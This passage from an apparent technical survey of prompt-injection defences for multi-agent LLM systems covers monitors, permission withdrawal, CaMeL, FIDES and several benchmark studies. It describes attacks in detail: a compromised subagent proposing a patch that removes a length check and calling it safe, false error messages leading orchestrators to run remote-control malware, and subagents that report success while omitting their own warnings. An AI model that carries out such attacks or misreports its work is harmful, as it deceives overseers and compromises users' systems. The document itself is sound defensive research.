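| OPEN_REPORT() | No arguments: the monitor supplies the issue that the parent named at the start | 1 | Used up |
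| RUN_TEST(test) | The test is in the repository's own list | 5 | Available |
| PROPOSE_PATCH(diff) | The patch applies cleanly, has at most 200 lines and changes only modules already supplied | 1 | Available |
| REPORT(text) | The text has at most 2,000 characters | 1, and it ends the run | Available |

For PROPOSE_PATCH, the monitor stores the patch until somebody approves it, so the request itself doesn't change the repository. RUN_TEST starts a second container that has no credentials either. The table has no entry for mail or deployment.

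Each check uses something the monitor already has: the issue number, the lock file, the list of tests, or its own count of earlier requests. The monitor can also track when the subagent has seen a stranger's text, because it delivers that text itself. OpenSSH's monitor would end the run at the first forbidden request. Even uncompromised LLMs make enough mistakes that this would waste a lot of work, so the log reader's monitor returns a fixed error and ends the run at the third refusal. Claude Code's auto mode has a similar limit of three blocks in a row or twenty in a session.

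In an honest run, the stranger chooses "parser" from a menu on the issue form, so the parent can name the module in the task without repeating any of the stranger's own words.

1. GET_SOURCE("parser"). The monitor copies the parser's files into the container.
2. GET_PACKAGE("testkit"). The monitor downloads the version in the lock file, using a registry token that the subagent never sees.
3. OPEN_REPORT(). The monitor withdraws the first two requests and then delivers the forty pages of logs.
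4. RUN_TEST("test_long_header"). The test fails in the way the stranger described.
5. PROPOSE_PATCH, with a one-line correction. The monitor stores it.
6. REPORT, with a short explanation. The run ends.

A hostile run begins with the same three requests, but page 31 of the logs contains an injection.

4. DEPLOY("latest"). The table has no such request, so the monitor refuses.
5. GET_SOURCE("billing"). The monitor has withdrawn this request, so it refuses again.
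6. PROPOSE_PATCH, with a change to the parser that removes a length check. The patch is short and touches only the parser, so the monitor stores it.
7. REPORT, with a text that calls the patch urgent and safe. The text is short enough, so the monitor passes it on.

The attacker gets neither the deployment token nor the billing code. But a harmful patch is now waiting for approval, along with a recommendation to accept it.

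### Withdrawing requests after untrusted text

The log reader's table shrinks when the report arrives because an injection can use only what is still available after the subagent reads it. *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* (2026) proposes a general rule of this kind, in which the system around an agent marks it as contaminated once it has read untrusted content. The agent may still summarise, classify and extract, but the system refuses high-risk actions or requires approval for them. Only a fresh context or a decision from outside the model removes the mark, since a compromised model would declare itself clean.

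The timing has to be exact. Dongol (2026), in *Relativising Integrity and Robustness*, compares agents with a reference copy whose model never obeys untrusted text, and asks whether an attacker can make the real agent leak or do anything more. Withdrawing every tool that an injection could call, at or before the first untrusted read, passes this test. Several similar defences fail it:

- If the agent reads an email and then a secret, and locks its tools only after both, an injection in the email can send the secret before the lock.
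- If a loop returns the tools at the start of each round but keeps the old context, an injection from the previous round can use them. Starting each round with a fresh session fixes this.
- If a tool works only once, an injection can use it before the agent makes its own honest call.
- If the user approves a tool for its next call, an injection can make that call. Approving one exact call is safe, provided the model doesn't go on obeying injections forever.

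The once-only limit in the log reader's table has the weakness that Dongol describes. It ensures that the monitor stores at most one patch, but an injection can control what that patch contains.

Withdrawing permissions early also blocks legitimate work. In one of Dongol's cases, a user asks an agent to pay a bill that contains an instruction to pay the attacker too. Withdrawing the payment tool when the agent opens the bill stops both payments. A list of permitted payees allows the legitimate payment, but doesn't stop an injection that pays a listed company twice. The log reader has the same problem if the logs point to a module it didn't request beforehand. It has to report this, and the parent has to start a new subagent with the extra module.

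### Separation of Duties

Another problem is that somebody might approve one version of the stored patch and the harness might then apply a different one. Jing studied this gap between approval and execution. In his architecture, a planner drafts an action, a policy gate allows it, denies it or asks a person, an executor carries it out, and an auditor reviews the log. The planner can submit a shell command or a structured intent, which is a record with an operation from a fixed list, full file paths and typed arguments. With an intent, the gate doesn't have to work out what shell code would do.

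An approval applies to the exact bytes that will run. The gate hashes the file when approving it, and the executor hashes it again before running it. Each approval works only once. Jing added both rules after tests broke earlier versions. The first version checked only the description of the action, so an attacker could get a harmless script approved and then replace it. Two of seven such attacks deleted a decoy file before the fix, and none ran after it.

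The benchmark has 313 cases: 54 ordinary operations, 74 openly dangerous ones, 122 attempts to disguise a dangerous command, 31 attacks on the approval process and 32 deliberate faults, such as a missing policy file. Jing ran it on eight variants of the system. These are the main results, with attack success measured on the 117 disguised commands that could actually run:

| Variant | Attack success | Ordinary tasks wrongly denied |
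| --- | --- | --- |
| Direct execution | 98.3% | 0% |
| A gate that checks command text | 43.6% | 0% |
| Full architecture | 30.8% | 0% |
| The same, checking file hashes before execution | 30.8% | 0% |
| The same, with an operating-system sandbox | 7.7% | 11.1% |

A variant that accepted only structured intents let through 22.2% of attacks, but this figure isn't comparable with the others because only 18 of the attacks could be written as intents. The hash check made no difference to disguised commands because it is designed to catch changes made after approval. It raised the share of those changes that were blocked from 61.3% to 90.3%.

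The gate missed almost a third of the disguised commands because Windows offers many ways to name the same file, such as old-style short names, links between folders, and Python code that opens the file itself. The sandbox doesn't depend on the name, and it stopped most of the remaining successful attacks. This is good evidence for the isolation that Premise 2 requires and weaker evidence for the gate. Jing says it would be a mistake to credit the architecture with the whole fall in successful attacks.

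The 7.7% comes from a model of the sandbox's behaviour. Jing also ran 94 of the commands against the real sandbox. Of the 66 that gave a usable result, five (7.6%) took effect. Three of these deleted files inside the agent's own workspace, where the sandbox permits changes. One result was unclear because the agent had created the files itself. The fifth deleted a decoy on another drive, because the sandbox blocked writing there but not deleting. The two figures agree closely partly by luck, since the model had predicted none of the five.

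In all six false denials, out of 54 ordinary tasks, the gate approved the task but the sandbox blocked it, mostly because the two had different lists of writable folders. Better configuration could probably prevent some of these denials. The attack figure covers only disguised commands, and the paper reports a separate false-allow rate of 23.0% for the version with the sandbox. All these results come from one Windows machine, and Jing excludes attacks by several cooperating agents.

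### Holding effects back until there is more evidence

Some requests look the same whether they are legitimate or malicious. *KAIROS* (Hempel, Loose and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent setting up a repository using an online guide that tells it to install a git hook. Many projects use such hooks, so refusing them all would break ordinary work, but this one may be malicious.

Their system, Kairos, can release, refuse or defer an effect. It sits at the boundary of the virtual machine the agent runs in, so it handles tool calls and scripts the same way. It keeps a deferred file change in a separate layer that only the agent can see. It can also hold back an outgoing request and give the agent a stand-in reply, and the agent carries on working. In the example, the agent makes a commit, which runs the hook, and the hook tries to send out a private key. Kairos refuses to send the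 key and then discards the hook.

A fixed policy makes most of the decisions. It refuses any effect that breaks an explicit rule. It releases an effect if the values that control it, such as a recipient or web address, come from a trusted source and the destination is allowed to receive the data. The policy sends all other effects to an oracle, which can be a person but was a second language model in the tests. The oracle can't release anything the policy has refused.

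Hempel and colleagues used three benchmarks. AgentDojo has tasks in simulated applications such as online banking, AgentDyn has more open-ended tasks, and AutoDojo has an attacker that rewrites its injections over six rounds to get past the defence.

| Benchmark and agent model | Attack success without and with Kairos | Tasks completed when there is no attack, without and with Kairos |
| --- | --- | --- |
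| AgentDojo, GPT-4.1 | 47.0% → 2.7% | 82.7% → 85.1% |
| AgentDyn, GPT-4o | 37.8% → 1.7% | 53.3% → 51.7% |
| AutoDojo, GPT-4o-mini | 52.4% → 8.8% | 66.7% → 65.3% |

Without the oracle, when Kairos refused everything that the policy couldn't approve, attack success on AgentDojo stayed about the same, but the agent completed only 42.7% of ordinary tasks. The fixed policy therefore provides nearly all the security, and the oracle, a language model, makes the system usable. This is a problem for Premise 3, because about half of the tasks that Kairos completes depend on a decision that no fixed rule could make. The AutoDojo attacks that still succeed exploit the oracle in tasks where the user tells the agent to follow a document. The oracle treats the attacker's instructions in the document as authorised by the user.

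Holding effects back also makes the agent complete fewer long tasks. In the AgentDyn cases with an injection, the agent completed 37.1% of the user's tasks with Kairos and 55.5% without it, because later steps often needed a result that Kairos was still holding.

The tests provide only limited evidence about a compromised subagent. Kairos recognises a value's origin by matching text, and Hempel and colleagues assume that the agent obeys injections but doesn't disguise the values it handles. A fully hostile agent could encode a password before sending it, so that the text no longer matches. Kairos then guarantees only that nothing leaves without a decision, and the decision may be wrong. The benchmarks also simulate their tools, so an adapter passed the tool calls to Kairos, and the attacks never tested the virtual machine's boundary.

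### Trinity's planner and worker

Bhattarai and Vu (2026), in *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries*, cite the OpenSSH paper for the privilege separation in their Trinity architecture, but they use "worker" for the high-privilege side. Trinity's planner has low privileges, like OpenSSH's worker, and reads documents from strangers. Trinity's worker carries out approved actions and reads only labelled summaries or extracted fields, never the raw documents.

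The monitor in Trinity is the Command Gate, which contains no LLM. The planner proposes an action from a finite set, and the gate applies a fixed function

σ(action, parameters, context) = allow or deny

where the context includes the user's identity and labels for where the data came from. A trusted adapter then turns an allowed action into a real tool call. Bhattarai and Vu prove that no output from the model can make the gate run an action that σ denies, provided that the gate is correct and every action passes through it. Those conditions contain most of the difficulty.

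Under one of their sample rules, the gate denies any action that reads confidential data if the most recent input is untrusted, unless the user confirms the action. As worded, the rule has the same weakness that Dongol found in loops that restore access to tools too early. A trusted message could arrive next and lift the restriction while the injection is still in the planner's context. A rule based on everything the planner has read since its last fresh start would avoid this.

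Trinity has no experimental results. Bhattarai and Vu set targets of no forbidden actions on injection benchmarks, fewer than 5% of harmless requests blocked, and less than a 10% loss in task success. On AgentDojo, the strict version of Kairos had a loss in task success far above 10%.

### Lists for open-ended work

OpenSSH's developers could write a single list of permitted requests to cover every login because the protocol determines what a login involves. Nobody knows at the start what fixing a difficult bug will require, so a short list may leave out a request the fix needs. Results on the AgentDyn benchmark give this objection some support. In tests by Hempel and colleagues, an agent using Progent, a defence in which a language model writes a tool policy from the user's task, completed 78.2% of ordinary AgentDojo tasks. On AgentDyn's open-ended tasks, according to the benchmark's own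 figures, an agent using Progent completed 6.7% and an agent with no defence completed 53.3%.

Bhattarai and Vu reply that a developer can add any legitimate action to the list except unlimited execution of free-form commands. That exception is large for a coding agent, because even running a test executes whatever code is in the repository. Under the log reader's table, the test runs in a container where it can reach nothing of value, so the container provides the security and the monitor only has to check the test's name.

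A more practical reply is to write a new list for each task and let it change as the work proceeds. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *Lingering Authority*, does this with a monitor called PORTICO. Each task has a contract that states what the agent may use at the start, what it may request later, what ends each later permission, and what it may never do. In one task, the agent has to add a timeout setting to a program's interface and then to its serialization code, which converts data for storage or transmission:

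1. The agent starts with the interface file, its test and the test command.
2. It tries to read the packaging notes. The contract forbids this, so the monitor refuses.
3. It requests the serialization file. The contract lists this as a possible extension, so the monitor issues a temporary handle for it.
4. It reads and edits the file through the handle.
5. The tests pass, and the monitor cancels the handle.
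6. It tries to use the old handle again, and the monitor refuses.

PORTICO relies on events it can observe, such as the result of a test it started itself, so the agent can't extend a permission by arguing for it or end the stage by announcing that the work is complete. In the experiments, PORTICO refused all ten attempts to reuse an expired permission, whereas a version that never cancelled permissions allowed all ten. This confirms that the mechanism works, but Santos-Grueiro used the same contracts to enforce the rules and to score most of the runs, so the results don't show that the contracts were right. A contract that is too narrow blocks necessary work, and the monitor will enforce a mistaken extension just as it would a correct one.

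Someone therefore still has to foresee that the timeout task might need the serialization file. If a developer writes each contract by hand, delegation becomes much less convenient. If the parent LLM writes it, the developer still has to set an outer limit, as with the parent's tool grants. Per-task lists make Premise 3 achievable for work that someone can describe in advance, but it is unclear how much of a coding agent's work is like that.

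A better list of allowed requests also doesn't help the monitor judge free text. Any list for the log reader must include something like REPORT, and the monitor will pass on a report whether it is true or false.

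## Why a natural-language report can carry the attack to the parent

In the log reader's hostile run, the monitor stored a harmful patch and passed the parent a short report that described the patch as urgent and safe. Premise 4 requires that reading the report cannot change what the parent is trying to do. But the parent uses the report to decide what to do next, so the report has to influence the parent, and a compromised subagent can abuse that influence.

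### How text turns into borrowed authority

The subagent's report enters the parent's context alongside the user's request, and the same model reads both. Labels and training can make the model give the report less weight than the request, but not reliably. If the parent has a shell and a deployment token, whoever writes the report has some influence over how the parent uses them, even if the subagent has no tools.

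A hostile report can attack the parent with an injected instruction or a false finding. An injected instruction succeeds if the parent treats it as an order from the user or the developer. A false finding might be that the length check was causing the crash. If the parent accepts this, it will apply the patch that removes the check, because the user asked for a fix. The attacker's change then ends up in the repository even though the parent followed only the user's instructions.

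A compromised OpenSSH worker can redirect the monitor only through a programming error, which the developers can fix. A subagent's hostile report can redirect the parent even when the harness has no bug to fix. The report's text is valid and within the length limit, so the harness handles it as the developers intended. A filter that caught every false finding would have to determine independently why the program crashed, which is the job the parent delegated to the subagent.

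### Experiments with false error messages

*Multi-Agent Systems Execute Arbitrary Malicious Code* (Triedman, Jha and Shmatikov, 2025) tested whether a web page or a file could make a group of agents run an attacker's program. The tests used three open-source frameworks, AutoGen, CrewAI and MetaGPT, mostly with default settings. In a typical setup, an orchestrator (the parent agent) gives subtasks to subagents that browse the web, read files, write code or run it.

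In the main test, the user asks for the contents of a web page, which contains a false error message. The browsing subagent passes this on as the outcome of its work. The orchestrator tries to get past the error, and the system ends up downloading and running a program that gives the attacker remote control of the machine. These are the shares of runs in which that happened, with 60 runs for most combinations:

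| Framework | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Gemini 1.5 Flash |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AutoGen, Magentic-One orchestrator | 58% | 88% | 88% | 33% |
| AutoGen, Selector orchestrator | 65% | 98% | 78% | 38% |
| AutoGen, agents in a fixed order | 73% | 100% | 73% | 60% |
| CrewAI | 62% | 43% | Not tested | Not tested |
| MetaGPT | 90% | 88% | 14% | 2% |

The paper gives averages of 45% to 64% for the five setups. The 58% for AutoGen's fixed order must be wrong, since all four models scored higher. Older injection texts, which tell an agent to do something else, succeeded in at most 1% of runs. When a user asked for the malicious program directly, GPT-4o never ran it and GPT-4o-mini ran it 6% of the time. The models' training against harmful requests therefore did little to stop them from running the same program when it looked like the way around an error.

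The subagents in these tests relayed what they had read but were not under the attacker's control. Triedman and colleagues call them confused deputies because their reports made a stranger's text look like the system's own output. The orchestrator is also a confused deputy, since it can have code run and does so on behalf of whoever wrote a web page. A compromised subagent could go further and tailor its report to the parent's task.

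Some failures happened because the report left something out. In several CrewAI runs, the coding subagent recognised the program as malicious and wrote warnings into the code. It then reported success without mentioning them, and the orchestrator told it to run the code. In one AutoGen run, the coding subagent refused to write anything malicious, so the file-reading subagent wrote a similar program itself. It added a comment that nobody should execute the program, but another subagent did.

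A more capable orchestrator did not make the system safer. In a CrewAI test where the attacker tried to steal personal data, more thefts succeeded with GPT-4o as the orchestrator than with GPT-4o-mini, whichever of the two models ran the subagents. Triedman and colleagues suggest that a better model completes the attack's many steps more reliably. All these models are now old, so the percentages are weak evidence about current ones.

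### Requests from one agent to another

Lupinacci, Pironti and colleagues (2025), in *The Dark Side of LLMs*, tried to get 18 models, current in July 2025, to install malware. They delivered the hostile text in three ways:

| Source of the hostile text | Models that ran the malware at least once |
| --- | --- |
| The user's prompt | 17 (94.4%) |
| A document the agent retrieves | 15 (83.3%) |
| A request from another agent | 18 (100%) |

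In the test with two agents, one read the documents but had no terminal, and the other had a terminal and carried out requests. The first agent followed the hostile document's instructions and asked the second to run the command. Gemini 2.5 Pro and two Llama models had refused the command when they found it in a document, but ran it when another agent asked. This setup resembles a worker sending requests to a privileged monitor more than a subagent reporting back to its parent.

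The 100% is the share of models that failed at least once in up to 18 attempts (six prompts, up to three runs each), so it doesn't measure how often each model failed. Still, one of the six prompts worked on all 18 models in the two-agent test.

Lupinacci and colleagues conclude that models trust other agents more than they trust people or documents. Their experiment doesn't isolate the effect of trust, because two other things also changed. The agent with the terminal only had to execute what its partner sent, and the command reached it without the suspicious text that had surrounded it in the document. A parent with its own task from a user might be more careful, but a subagent's report can also remove the context that would have revealed an attack.

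Three of the models were also tested with limited tools. When the second agent had only a tool for checking a network connection, the attack failed, because the agent extracted the address it needed and dropped the rest of the message. When it had a file-search tool that can also run commands, the attack succeeded with all three models.

### How an orchestrator hands out authority

A subagent's report can affect both what the parent does and which permissions it grants next. *Trust the Brand, Lose Control* (Mao, Qian et al., 2026) studies this with a benchmark called TrustFork. An orchestrator works with four subagents and cannot change files itself, so every change goes through a subagent it has authorised. One subagent secretly has a risky goal, such as following the instructions in a poisoned add-on, and the other three are loyal to the user. The paper reports 27,826 valid runs from 16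 combinations of a model and a harness.

When another subagent's evidence contradicted the risky subagent, the orchestrator still adopted the risky subagent's recommendation or let it carry out the work in 72.0% of cases on average. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the rate was 48.6% in the OpenCode harness and 55.4% in the Pi harness.

These percentages describe a small part of the data, since the benchmark records authority that persisted after a contradiction in only 760 runs. They also don't measure harm. Kimi K3 reached 92.0% but had the lowest harm score in OpenCode. A language model judged the runs, and its agreement with human experts on this measure was good but not perfect (Cohen's kappa of 0.72, where 1 is complete agreement).

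A parent that compares answers from several subagents can still adopt an unsafe recommendation. When the orchestrator had to consult all four subagents, it adopted unsafe recommendations in 33.5% of the tasks with an unsafe response, down from 63.8% when it could choose how many to consult. When one response recommended a dangerous action, a safer response was available in 84.0% of tasks and decided the outcome in only 25.0%. The risk still spread in 13.4% of tasks when a correction arrived before the first action, compared with 56.5% when it arrived afterwards.

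The orchestrator also saw a label for each subagent, which the researchers could falsify. Some labels showed whether a subagent was from the orchestrator's model family (GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Luna, for example, are from the same family). The orchestrator obtained the risky subagent's response in 25.9% of tasks when the family labels were true and in 74.6% when they were reversed. That response determined what the system did in 18.1% and 25.3% of tasks, respectively. The labels may not explain the whole difference, because the models behind them also changed in the paper's examples.

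Mao and colleagues tried proving to the orchestrator that the labels were genuine. This made the harm scores worse in all three harnesses, while hiding the labels improved most measures. A credential that identifies the log reader confirms who wrote the report, but it could also make the parent trust the report too much.

### Injection rates in current models

Laboratories now train models to resist prompt injection. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes adversarial training in which an automated attacker, GPT-Red, keeps producing injections and the model learns to resist them while still completing its task. In OpenAI's tests with hostile text in web pages, files and other outside material, Astra resisted 99.79% of attacks, compared with 96.23% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI used GPT-Red in both training and these tests, so Astra may do less well against attackers with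 a different style.

Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems by attacking them, provides a more independent check. Its benchmark measures how often at least one of several attempts succeeds:

| Model | At least one success in 15 attempts |
| --- | --- |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 27.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 8.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% |

The OpenAI figures come from the system card and the Claude figures from The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. The two companies may have used different versions of the benchmark or different safeguards, so comparisons within one company are safer than those between the two. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports that the model performed similarly to or better than Opus 5 on every prompt injection test in the card.

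Attacks usually succeed more often when the attacker can adapt to the model's responses. According to VentureBeat, an adaptive attacker from Gray Swan succeeded against Opus 4.8 in 7.03% of single attempts in a coding environment, or 2.09% with Anthropic's extra safeguards. In a browser, professional testers hijacked the same model 31.5% of the time without those safeguards. The rate for Opus 5 was 0% in 129 browser scenarios, although that result may include safeguards. Even if the scenarios were a random sample of real ones, the true rate could still be as high as about 2.3%, at 95% confidence.

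None of these tests puts the hostile text in a report from the model's own subagent, and a parent has more reason to believe such a report than a web page. The closest is an OpenAI test in which an agent finds a message board where other agents seem to have left improper instructions. GPT-5.6 Sol followed them in 52% of runs and Astra in none. But the messages seemed to come from unfamiliar agents, and OpenAI notes that its measurements don't cover communication between one user's agents in the same Codex harness.

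### Many attempts at a low success rate

Suppose that a hostile report persuades the parent once in 1,000 times. This is roughly what the best of the Gray Swan results implies: if attempts were independent, a 2.0% chance of success in 15 attempts would mean about 0.13% per attempt. For a success rate p and n independent attempts, the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With p = 0.001 and n = 1,000, the chance of persuading the parent at least once is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%. If training lowers p to 0.0001, the chance falls to 9.5%, and at p = 0.00001 it is 1.0%.

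An attacker could file one bug report with each of 1,000 projects that use the same coding assistant, and expect to get into one of them. A company that received all 1,000 reports would probably notice. This assumes, as a cautious designer should, that each bug report compromises the subagent that reads it.

Real attempts aren't independent. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives success rates for an older model of 4.7% for one attempt, 33.6% for ten and 63% for a hundred. The formula would predict 38% for ten and over 99% for a hundred. Attacks seem to fail almost every time in some situations and succeed quickly in others, so an attacker who keeps trying the same target gains less than the formula predicts.

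But attackers can also learn between attempts. Anyone can pay for access to a popular model, set it up like the parent and test reports on it in private. The target company never sees the failures, and the one report it receives may have a much better than one-in-1,000 chance of working. Published rates are averages over a set of attacks, and a competent attacker will send the best one. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* cautions that such rates are not the probability of a breach in real use.

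### The same model on both sides

To attack the parent through the log reader, the bug report must compromise the subagent, and the subagent's report must then persuade the parent. A second LLM would be a strong defence if these two steps were independent and each succeeded 0.21% of the time, which is Astra's failure rate in OpenAI's own test. The attack would then succeed about once in 227,000 attempts.

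The two steps are unlikely to be independent, because the parent and subagent often run the same model. In Claude Code, a fork always runs the same model as its parent. Text that exploits a weakness in the subagent may then also work on the parent, if the subagent copies it into the report. In the worst case, the second step succeeds whenever the first does, and the combined rate equals the first step's rate of 0.21%, or about one in 480. OpenSSH's worker and monitor were also copies of one program in 2003, but the monitor didn't run the complicated parsing code on the client's data. An LLM has no equivalent separation, because it uses the same network to read a bug report and a subagent's report about it.

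Mao and colleagues found some evidence that a model from a different family makes a better check. The orchestrator still preferred the risky response in 24.0% of tasks after a correction from a subagent in its own model family, compared with 3.3% after a correction from a subagent in another family. These figures measure how well a correction works, so they don't show whether one injection can deceive two copies of a model.

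Triedman and colleagues' tests of mixed pairs in CrewAI are closer to that question, but the results are inconsistent. With GPT-4o as orchestrator, an attack through a web page gained remote control in 62% of runs when the subagents also ran GPT-4o and in 30% when they ran GPT-4o-mini. Data theft through a local file succeeded in 37% and 65% of runs, respectively. The matching pair was more vulnerable in five of the eight comparisons possible with the paper's data. Both models also come from OpenAI and may share much of their training.

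A single prompt worked on all 18 models that Lupinacci and colleagues tested, which suggests that models from different companies can share a weakness. Using another company's model for the parent probably makes some attacks harder, but a developer can't calculate the benefit by multiplying the two models' published failure rates.

A parent that accepts a hostile report may also pass it to subagents that inherit its context, the kind of spread Cai and colleagues warn about.

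### Whether training can replace a fixed program

Developers of these models can fairly reply that no monitor is perfect, and that an LLM parent would be one more component that occasionally fails. OpenSSH's monitor has had a memory error, a race condition and a password check that gave the wrong answer, yet administrators still trust it. Developers now train models to treat reports as data, and the models' failure rates have fallen quickly.

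The comparison favours the model in one respect. The OpenSSH flaw of November 2026 let attackers into vulnerable servers every time they tried, and a report that succeeds once in 1,000 times is much less useful to an attacker.

Once OpenSSH's developers release a fix, the same attack no longer works on an updated server. An error can return, as the race condition did, but people can find and correct its cause in the code, and OpenSSH's monitor is short enough for a person to read. Training lowers a model's failure rate but doesn't identify the attacks that still work, and nobody can examine the model's parameters and list the reports that would mislead it.

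Treating a report as data also helps much more against injected instructions than against false findings. A parent that ignores every instruction in the report still has to use its findings, or it gains nothing from the subagent. The parent can check some findings itself. If the subagent reports that the test now passes, for example, the parent can get the result from the monitor, which ran the test. But the harmful patch may pass every test if the project has none for the missing length check. The parent then has to read and judge a patch that the attacker also wrote.

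A well-trained parent is therefore a useful extra check, and may be enough where an occasional mistake does little harm. But it does not satisfy Premise 4, because a report can change what the parent does even when everything works as intended. A developer who gives the parent a shell and a deployment token needs to restrict what the subagent can write, for example to fixed types or very short messages, or keep its text from reaching the parent.

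## Narrowing the channel: opaque references, fixed types and short messages

Researchers have tried to keep a compromised subagent from redirecting its parent by replacing the subagent's report with a name that stands for the text, values from a fixed set, or messages of about a hundred characters.

### Names instead of text

Willison (2023), in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, proposed an assistant with two models. The privileged model takes the user's request and can call tools. The quarantined model reads text from strangers and has no tools. An ordinary program, the controller, runs both. It stores each result under a name and tells the privileged model only the name. Suppose the user wants a summary of the latest email:

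1. The privileged model requests the email. The controller fetches it and stores it as VAR1.
2. The privileged model requests a summary of VAR1. The controller gives the email's text to the quarantined model and stores the answer as VAR2.
3. The privileged model tells the controller to display VAR2, and the controller shows the summary to the user.

An injection in the email can make the summary false, but the privileged model reads only the two names, so Premise 4 holds for it. As an exception, Willison allowed the controller to give the privileged model an answer that the controller can verify, such as one category from a fixed list.

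Willison called this solution "pretty bad". It makes assistants harder to build, and one mistake that lets the quarantined model's text through undoes the protection. The user still reads the summary and may follow instructions in it.

Researchers at Google DeepMind later found another weakness. *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (Willison, 2025) explains it using a request to send Bob a document. The quarantined model has to extract Bob's address and the document's name from some meeting notes. An injection in the notes can make it return the attacker's address, and the privileged model then sends the document there. The assistant carries out the steps the user wanted, but with a wrong value in one of them.

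### One task in the CaMeL interpreter

DeepMind's solution, CaMeL, keeps the two models and adds a check on the values. The privileged model writes a complete program for the task in a restricted form of Python before either model reads any untrusted data. An interpreter then runs the program, records which earlier values each new value came from, and tags each value with its source and permitted readers. DeepMind calls these tags capabilities, although they only describe data and don't grant access as Hardy's capabilities do. *CaMeLoT* (2026) describes CaMeL's policies as Python functions that the interpreter runs whenever the program calls a tool.

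In an example from Willison, the user asks the assistant to find Bob's address in the last email and remind him about tomorrow's meeting. Suppose that the email contains an injection:

1. The privileged model reads only the user's request. It writes a program with three calls, which fetch the email, have the quarantined model extract an address, and send a reminder with a fixed subject and text to that address.
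2. The interpreter fetches the email, which the policy always permits. It stores the text in a variable and tags it as untrusted.
3. The quarantined model reads the email, obeys the injection and returns the attacker's address. The program requires an answer in the form of an email address, and this one has that form. The interpreter stores it and tags it as untrusted too, because it came from the email.
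4. Before sending the reminder, the interpreter checks the policy, which allows mail only to trusted recipients. The attacker's address isn't one of them, so the interpreter can ask the user.

The interpreter acts as the monitor here. The injection can't add a fourth call, because the program was complete before the email arrived. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) models a similar task mathematically and proves that an injection can't change the message's subject or body, while the recipient stays marked as untrusted.

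The tags record where an address came from, not whether it is correct. If Bob weren't among the user's known contacts, the interpreter would show the same approval prompt for his real address, and people who see many such prompts tend to approve them all. DeepMind's researchers acknowledge this problem, and also that someone has to write and maintain the policies.

*On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) uses computer-checked proofs to show what an injection can still do when the privileged model never reads untrusted text. The injection can't add a tool call, but it can corrupt an answer the program uses. In one case, an agent reads Alice's private notes and a stranger's email, has the quarantined model write a reply based on both, and sends it to the stranger. An injection makes the quarantined model quote the notes in the reply.

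If the interpreter tags the notes as private and refuses to send anything derived from them, the leak stops. But every legitimate reply is also derived from the notes, so the stranger never gets an answer.

Tags can also miss information. In another of Dongol's cases, the program sends the stranger a 1 or a 0, depending on the quarantined model's answer. Both numbers are public constants, so they pass the check, and the stranger learns one fact about the notes. CaMeL's strict mode is meant to prevent this by also tagging values according to the branch that produced them.

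### CaMeL between a parent and its subagents

The quarantined model is a subagent with no tools, but many subagents have tools and plan their own steps. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) tested whether CaMeL still works when each agent in a system of such subagents uses it.

They built a parent with two subagents, one that could query a database and one that could send email and Slack messages. The user asked for a summary of all job applicants to be sent to a colleague on Slack. The database contained an injected instruction to send the same data to an outside email address. The database agent and the parent both handled this text as a variable that their planners never read. But the parent's program put the summary into its instruction to the messaging agent. That agent treats the parent's instructions as the user's request, so its planner read the injection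 and added a step that emailed the data out.

Peters-Gill and colleagues call this boundary laundering, because the text becomes trusted by crossing from one agent to another. In their version, multi-CaMeL, each call to a subagent contains a message, which the subagent's planner reads, and variables, which hold data that the subagent's program can use but its planner can't read. The interpreter rejects any message that depends on a tool's output. The subagent's answer also returns to the parent as a variable, so a hostile answer can't change the parent's plan.

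The evaluation covered five models on a version of AgentDojo with subagents, using 949 attack cases for each model and setting. On average, attacks succeeded in 12.9% of cases without CaMeL, in 0.2% when each agent used ordinary CaMeL, and in none with multi-CaMeL. Without any defence, GPT-5.5 resisted every attack and Claude Fable 5 failed in only 1.5% of cases, so the stronger models leave little room for improvement on this benchmark. The design of multi-CaMeL is therefore a better argument for it than these percentages. Its guarantee requires a correct interpreter, and the current one can miss a dependency that passes through a branch of the program.

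On AssetOpsBench, a set of industrial maintenance tasks, ordinary CaMeL lowered task success by an average of 21.6 percentage points, and multi-CaMeL by another 3.2. For GPT-5.5 and Fable 5, the two strongest models, the reductions were 13.4 and 0.85 points. *ToolFence* (2026) adds that CaMeL runs much more slowly than simple filters, because the model has to write a program, rewrite it after errors and make extra calls to the quarantined model.

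Most of the failures happened because the parent had to plan before it had any data. An ordinary agent that finds something unexpected can call another tool, but a CaMeL agent can only follow branches that its program already contains. In several runs, a subagent couldn't find data for the requested machine or dates and returned data for similar ones, and the parent's program continued without detecting the substitution.

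This is a serious limit for the log reader. The parent could attach the subagent's report to a ticket or show it to the developer, but it couldn't read the report to decide which file to open.

### Labels on the conversation

*Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) contrasts CaMeL with FIDES, a Microsoft agent that may read a hidden value if it gives up some of its powers afterwards. Costa, Köpf and colleagues describe how FIDES works in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025).

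FIDES gives each piece of data two labels. The integrity label is either trusted or untrusted, and the confidentiality label is the set of people who may read the data. A value made from several others is untrusted if any of them is, and only people who may read all of them may read it. If A, B and C may read one document and B, C and D another, then a summary of both has the label

{A, B, C} ∩ {B, C, D} = {B, C}

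FIDES also labels the conversation. When a tool returns data that would make the conversation untrusted, FIDES stores that data in a variable and shows the model only the variable's name. It leaves trusted data visible. The model can open the variable, but doing so makes the conversation untrusted, and the policy blocks any consequential action from then on.

The model can also put a question about the hidden data to a quarantined model and restrict the form of the answer. Suppose the user asks for a calendar event if any of the last three emails requests a meeting:

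1. FIDES reads the emails into a variable.
2. A quarantined model answers whether they contain a meeting request, and may answer only yes or no.
3. The main model opens this answer.
4. If it is yes, a quarantined model extracts the date and the participants into a second variable.
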